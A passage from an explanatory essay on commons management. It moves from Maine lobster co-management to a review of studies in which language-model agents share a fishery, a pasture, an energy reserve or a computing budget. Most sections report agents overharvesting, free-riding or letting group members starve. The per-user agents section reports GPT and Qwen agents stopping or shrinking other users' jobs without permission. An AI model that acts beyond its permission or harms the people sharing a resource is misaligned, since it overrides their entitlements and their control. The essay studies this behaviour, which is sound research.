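In Maine, much of that limit came from politics. Acheson (2002), in *Rational choice, culture change, and fisheries management in the gulf of Maine*, credits the lobster industry's success to its ability to organise and win conservation laws. Over about 70 years, the laws, rising catches and a growing belief in conservation reinforced each other. New England fishers who caught groundfish, such as cod, never managed this, and their fishery ended up in crisis, with cheating and a "gold rush mentality". Acheson also blames biology, technology and rules imposed from above, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of politics. In 1995 Maine began sharing authority over lobster with fishers.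 Acheson, Stockwell and Wilson (2000), in *Evolution of the Maine Lobster Co-management Law*, judge the new system a clear success in letting fishers make rules.

The lobster fishers thus seem to have divided up the coast with little planning, but to have needed much organised argument to limit their catch. Experience still mattered to that argument, because a conservation law is easier to support when catches have risen after the previous one.

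## Do artificial agents that reason and talk do better?

Maine's lobster fishers talked, planned and learned from experience all at once, so we can't tell from their success how much each of these contributed. These factors are easier to separate in language-model agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) receives a written description of the agent's situation and responds with a message or an action. Researchers can let these agents talk or keep them silent, and can switch extended reasoning on or off. If users succeed because of advanced cognition, these agents should manage a shared resource better than agents that only learn from rewards.

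### Five agents and a lake

The usual test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses for good. In two other tasks with the same numbers, shepherds share a pasture where each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month, and factory owners pollute 1% of a river's water for every pallet of goods they make.

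With a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If one takes 20, the 40 tons left grow to only 80, so the group can take just 30 tons the next month, instead of 50, for the lake to refill. Each agent's share of that 20-ton loss is 4 tons. The greedy agent ends up 6 tons ahead and the group 10 tons behind, so this is the same kind of dilemma as the orchard. The agents have no beam or territory to keep each other out.

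Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each task, for up to 12 months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 each | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Talking helped. When the researchers removed the discussions for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22%. They used most of their messages to negotiate or share information, and only about 1% to make excuses or punish anyone. As in the experiments with people, agreements helped even though nothing enforced them. But the agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted fell from 53% to 33%.

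Models that were better at working out the sustainable catch, including when they had to guess what the others would take, also kept the resource going for longer. This fits the view that reasoning about other minds matters, but stronger models tend to be better at many things, so the correlation doesn't show that this particular ability made the difference.

### What if everyone did that?

Piatti and colleagues also tried to prompt "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to calculate it themselves.

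In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery task with three runs per model. They also created a mathematically equivalent task in which housemates must remove trash before the house becomes unlivable.

| Model | Fishery, months survived | Fishery with the added sentence | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
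| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The results for the GPT-4o agents suggest that the number in the sentence mattered. The agents kept the fish stock from collapsing with or without the sentence, but with it their catch rose from 71 to 116 tons each. Knowing the limit would explain why they fished more, whereas a moral reminder to hold back would not.

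Talk could also spread restraint from one model to another. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then cut back after the others proposed a limit, and the fish stock lasted. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock collapsed in the first month. The agents first talk after the first harvest, so the DeepSeek-V3 agents could not propose a limit in time.

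The best language models do much better on this lake than simple reward learners. In a version that Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) built for *Kant-Q*, ordinary Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month. But Q-learners that compared only outcomes in which everyone acts alike sustained it for all 12 months without language.

### Newer models that write their own laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the fishery harder by requiring each agent to get 7 units of fish a round or starve. Rehm tested eight newer models in groups of five, with five runs each. In some conditions the agents could only talk, and in others they could also pass laws, written as short computer programs, by majority vote. The laws could cap catches, fine offenders, redistribute fish or expel members.

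| Condition | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|
| Enough fish for all, talk only | 21 of 40 |
| Enough fish for all, talk and laws | 30 of 40 |
| Too few fish for five, talk only | 0 of 40 |
| Too few fish, talk and laws | 1 of 40 |
| Too few fish, talk, laws and extended reasoning | 11 of 40 |
| Too few fish, talk, laws and a stored reserve | 11 of 40 |

Even with enough fish, newer models that could talk failed in nearly half the runs, though results varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time, with or without laws. Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded with talk alone but succeeded in four of five runs with laws, while Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws. The overall gain from laws is no longer statistically significant after Rehm's correction for multiple comparisons.

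Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way. With talk alone, its groups never overfished and the lake always lasted, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived, even though the lake could have fed them all. Measuring only the fish stock would make this look like a complete success.

When there were too few fish for five, a group without a reserve had to lose members to survive. The agents often proposed laws to expel somebody, but in Rehm's main runs such laws passed only 1.6% of the time when the ballot named the victim. In a separate test, Rehm gave agents one expulsion law in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case described the removal in their own words, so they had generally understood the law. The agents could propose a remedy, but whether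 they adopted it depended heavily on how the ballot presented it.

### Does more reasoning help?

Extended reasoning raised the success rate of Rehm's agents under scarcity from 1 run in 40 to 11 in 40. In all 11 successes, the agents reduced the group's membership rather than feeding everyone from the same lake. But groups using Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted an average of only 2.8 rounds with extended reasoning, compared with 10.4 without it. Rehm didn't test extended reasoning when there was enough fish for everyone, a condition closer to the orchard.

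*Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study of public goods games, found that reasoning models became free-riders. Those games don't involve harvesting, so the two results don't directly conflict. Together, they show that thinking longer can make an agent better at pursuing either its own interest or the group's. In the orchard, for example, careful reasoning about its own payoff leads an agent to take the apple.

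Agents can also calculate the right answer and fail to act on it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini calculated the sustainable share correctly every time in a separate test, yet its groups used up the shared pool within one or two rounds of the full simulation. The study gave one agent more power than the rest. Across six models, how long the pool lasted was closely related to how much that agent took, but only weakly related to accuracy on the reasoning tests.

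Some failures come from shortsightedness, even where self-interest would favour restraint. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw on a shared energy reserve that replenished itself. The agents were copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. They couldn't communicate, and each was told to maintain its own electricity supply. They preserved the reserve when replenishment could cover demand, but there was little conflict to resolve in that case. When demand exceeded the maximum replenishment rate by 20%, all three models overdrew the reserve and reduced their own later supply.

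The researchers calculated that self-interested users who gave enough weight to later rounds would have sustained the reserve. So the agents could have done better without caring about each other. The experiment doesn't show whether talking would have corrected the mistake.

### When the group grows

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write strategies instead of choosing every move. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy, then turned it into code. In the common-pool game, players who held back took half as much as those who didn't. Players couldn't talk to each other, and saw only how many others had held back in the previous round.

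The researchers then simulated 512 people who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. On a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best), groups of four reached 91%, but groups of 64 reached only 15%. The game's growth rule helps explain the gap. Starting from a full stock, one greedy user in a group of four lowers the next round's stock by about 16%, while one in a group of 64 lowers it by less than 1%. A greedy user in the large group therefore loses very little from its own greed, and others have reason to copy it.

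Even when all 64 members of a large group used Gemini's public-spirited strategies, they achieved only about half of the possible range. Having an intelligent model write the strategies therefore doesn't remove the problems that copying and group size create for simpler users.

### An agent for every user

In practice, people may each send their own agent to use a shared resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent acting for everybody. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, including a clinic's calendar and a group food order. In the scenarios closest to a commons, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs.

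| Share of the best possible result, computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Messages raised the score substantially, but separate agents that could talk still scored less than half as much as the single agent. The single agent has the advantage of seeing every request and having no rival. The budget doesn't grow back, so these scenarios test whether agents can set priorities, not whether they can leave enough of a resource for it to regrow.

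Many of the agents failed by doing too little. As teams grew from four to sixteen members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports another case of underuse. Agents that share something therefore risk underusing it as well as overharvesting it.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. As in the 2017 commons game, pushing rivals aside could improve the group's total, although the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk would probably not consider it cooperation.

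More communication didn't always improve results. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and about 70% with them, though agents without them could still read shared patient notes. In the food orders and travel bookings, one user's agent nearly always sent the relevant request to the agent that placed the order, but the second agent often acted before the message reached it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

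Adding a team lead instructed to rank jobs by value made the computing teams of four and eight outperform the single agent. The agents could therefore use an institution once they had one. Ostrom's puzzle about who supplies the institution remains, because the researchers appointed the lead and wrote its instructions.

### Recall or reasoning?

The training data of language models covers the tragedy of the commons, and probably many of the experiments that researchers use to test these models. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that a model may reproduce findings from its training data, so cooperation that seems spontaneous may not be something the model discovered.

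A GovSim transcript in *Theory of Scene* (2026) shows why this question is hard to answer. All five agents each take 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it, and one justifies its choice by citing the textbook model of logistic growth. With the figures the agent quotes, that model would give a sustainable catch of 25 tons for the group, or 5 each, but the lake follows a doubling rule that allows 10 each. The agent's explanation appears to be recalled from a textbook, even though its catch fits the rule it was given.

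Recall alone doesn't guarantee success. The older models had almost certainly read about the tragedy of the commons too, and most of them still emptied the lake in the first month. Familiarity with the wording also seems to matter, since several models that failed at the fishing task succeeded at the trash task. Curvo and colleagues noticed that agents discussed taking turns with the trash but not with the fish, perhaps because people so often write about sharing chores. A simpler explanation may be that a model that chooses large numbers in both tasks will empty the lake in one and clean the house in the other.

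An agent may also cooperate out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested this by varying the size of the risk and the partners' behaviour in a game where a group must contribute to avoid a shared loss. It found that the agents cooperated but didn't adapt. Such a habit could save a fishery, but the success would be due to the model's training, and the habit might fail when conditions changed.

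People also rely on inherited knowledge and habits, so neither objection makes these successes worthless. But both make it harder to attribute the successes to the reasoning an agent does during the game. A better test would use an unfamiliar growth rule and run the same model while turning talk and reasoning on and off separately.

Agents that could use language, do arithmetic and negotiate still ruined resources they could have sustained, so those abilities are not sufficient to prevent overuse. Most of the 2026 studies used small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may fail less often. These failures don't show that talk is unnecessary, because only agents that succeed without talking could show that. In GovSim, removing the discussions made the best models do worse.
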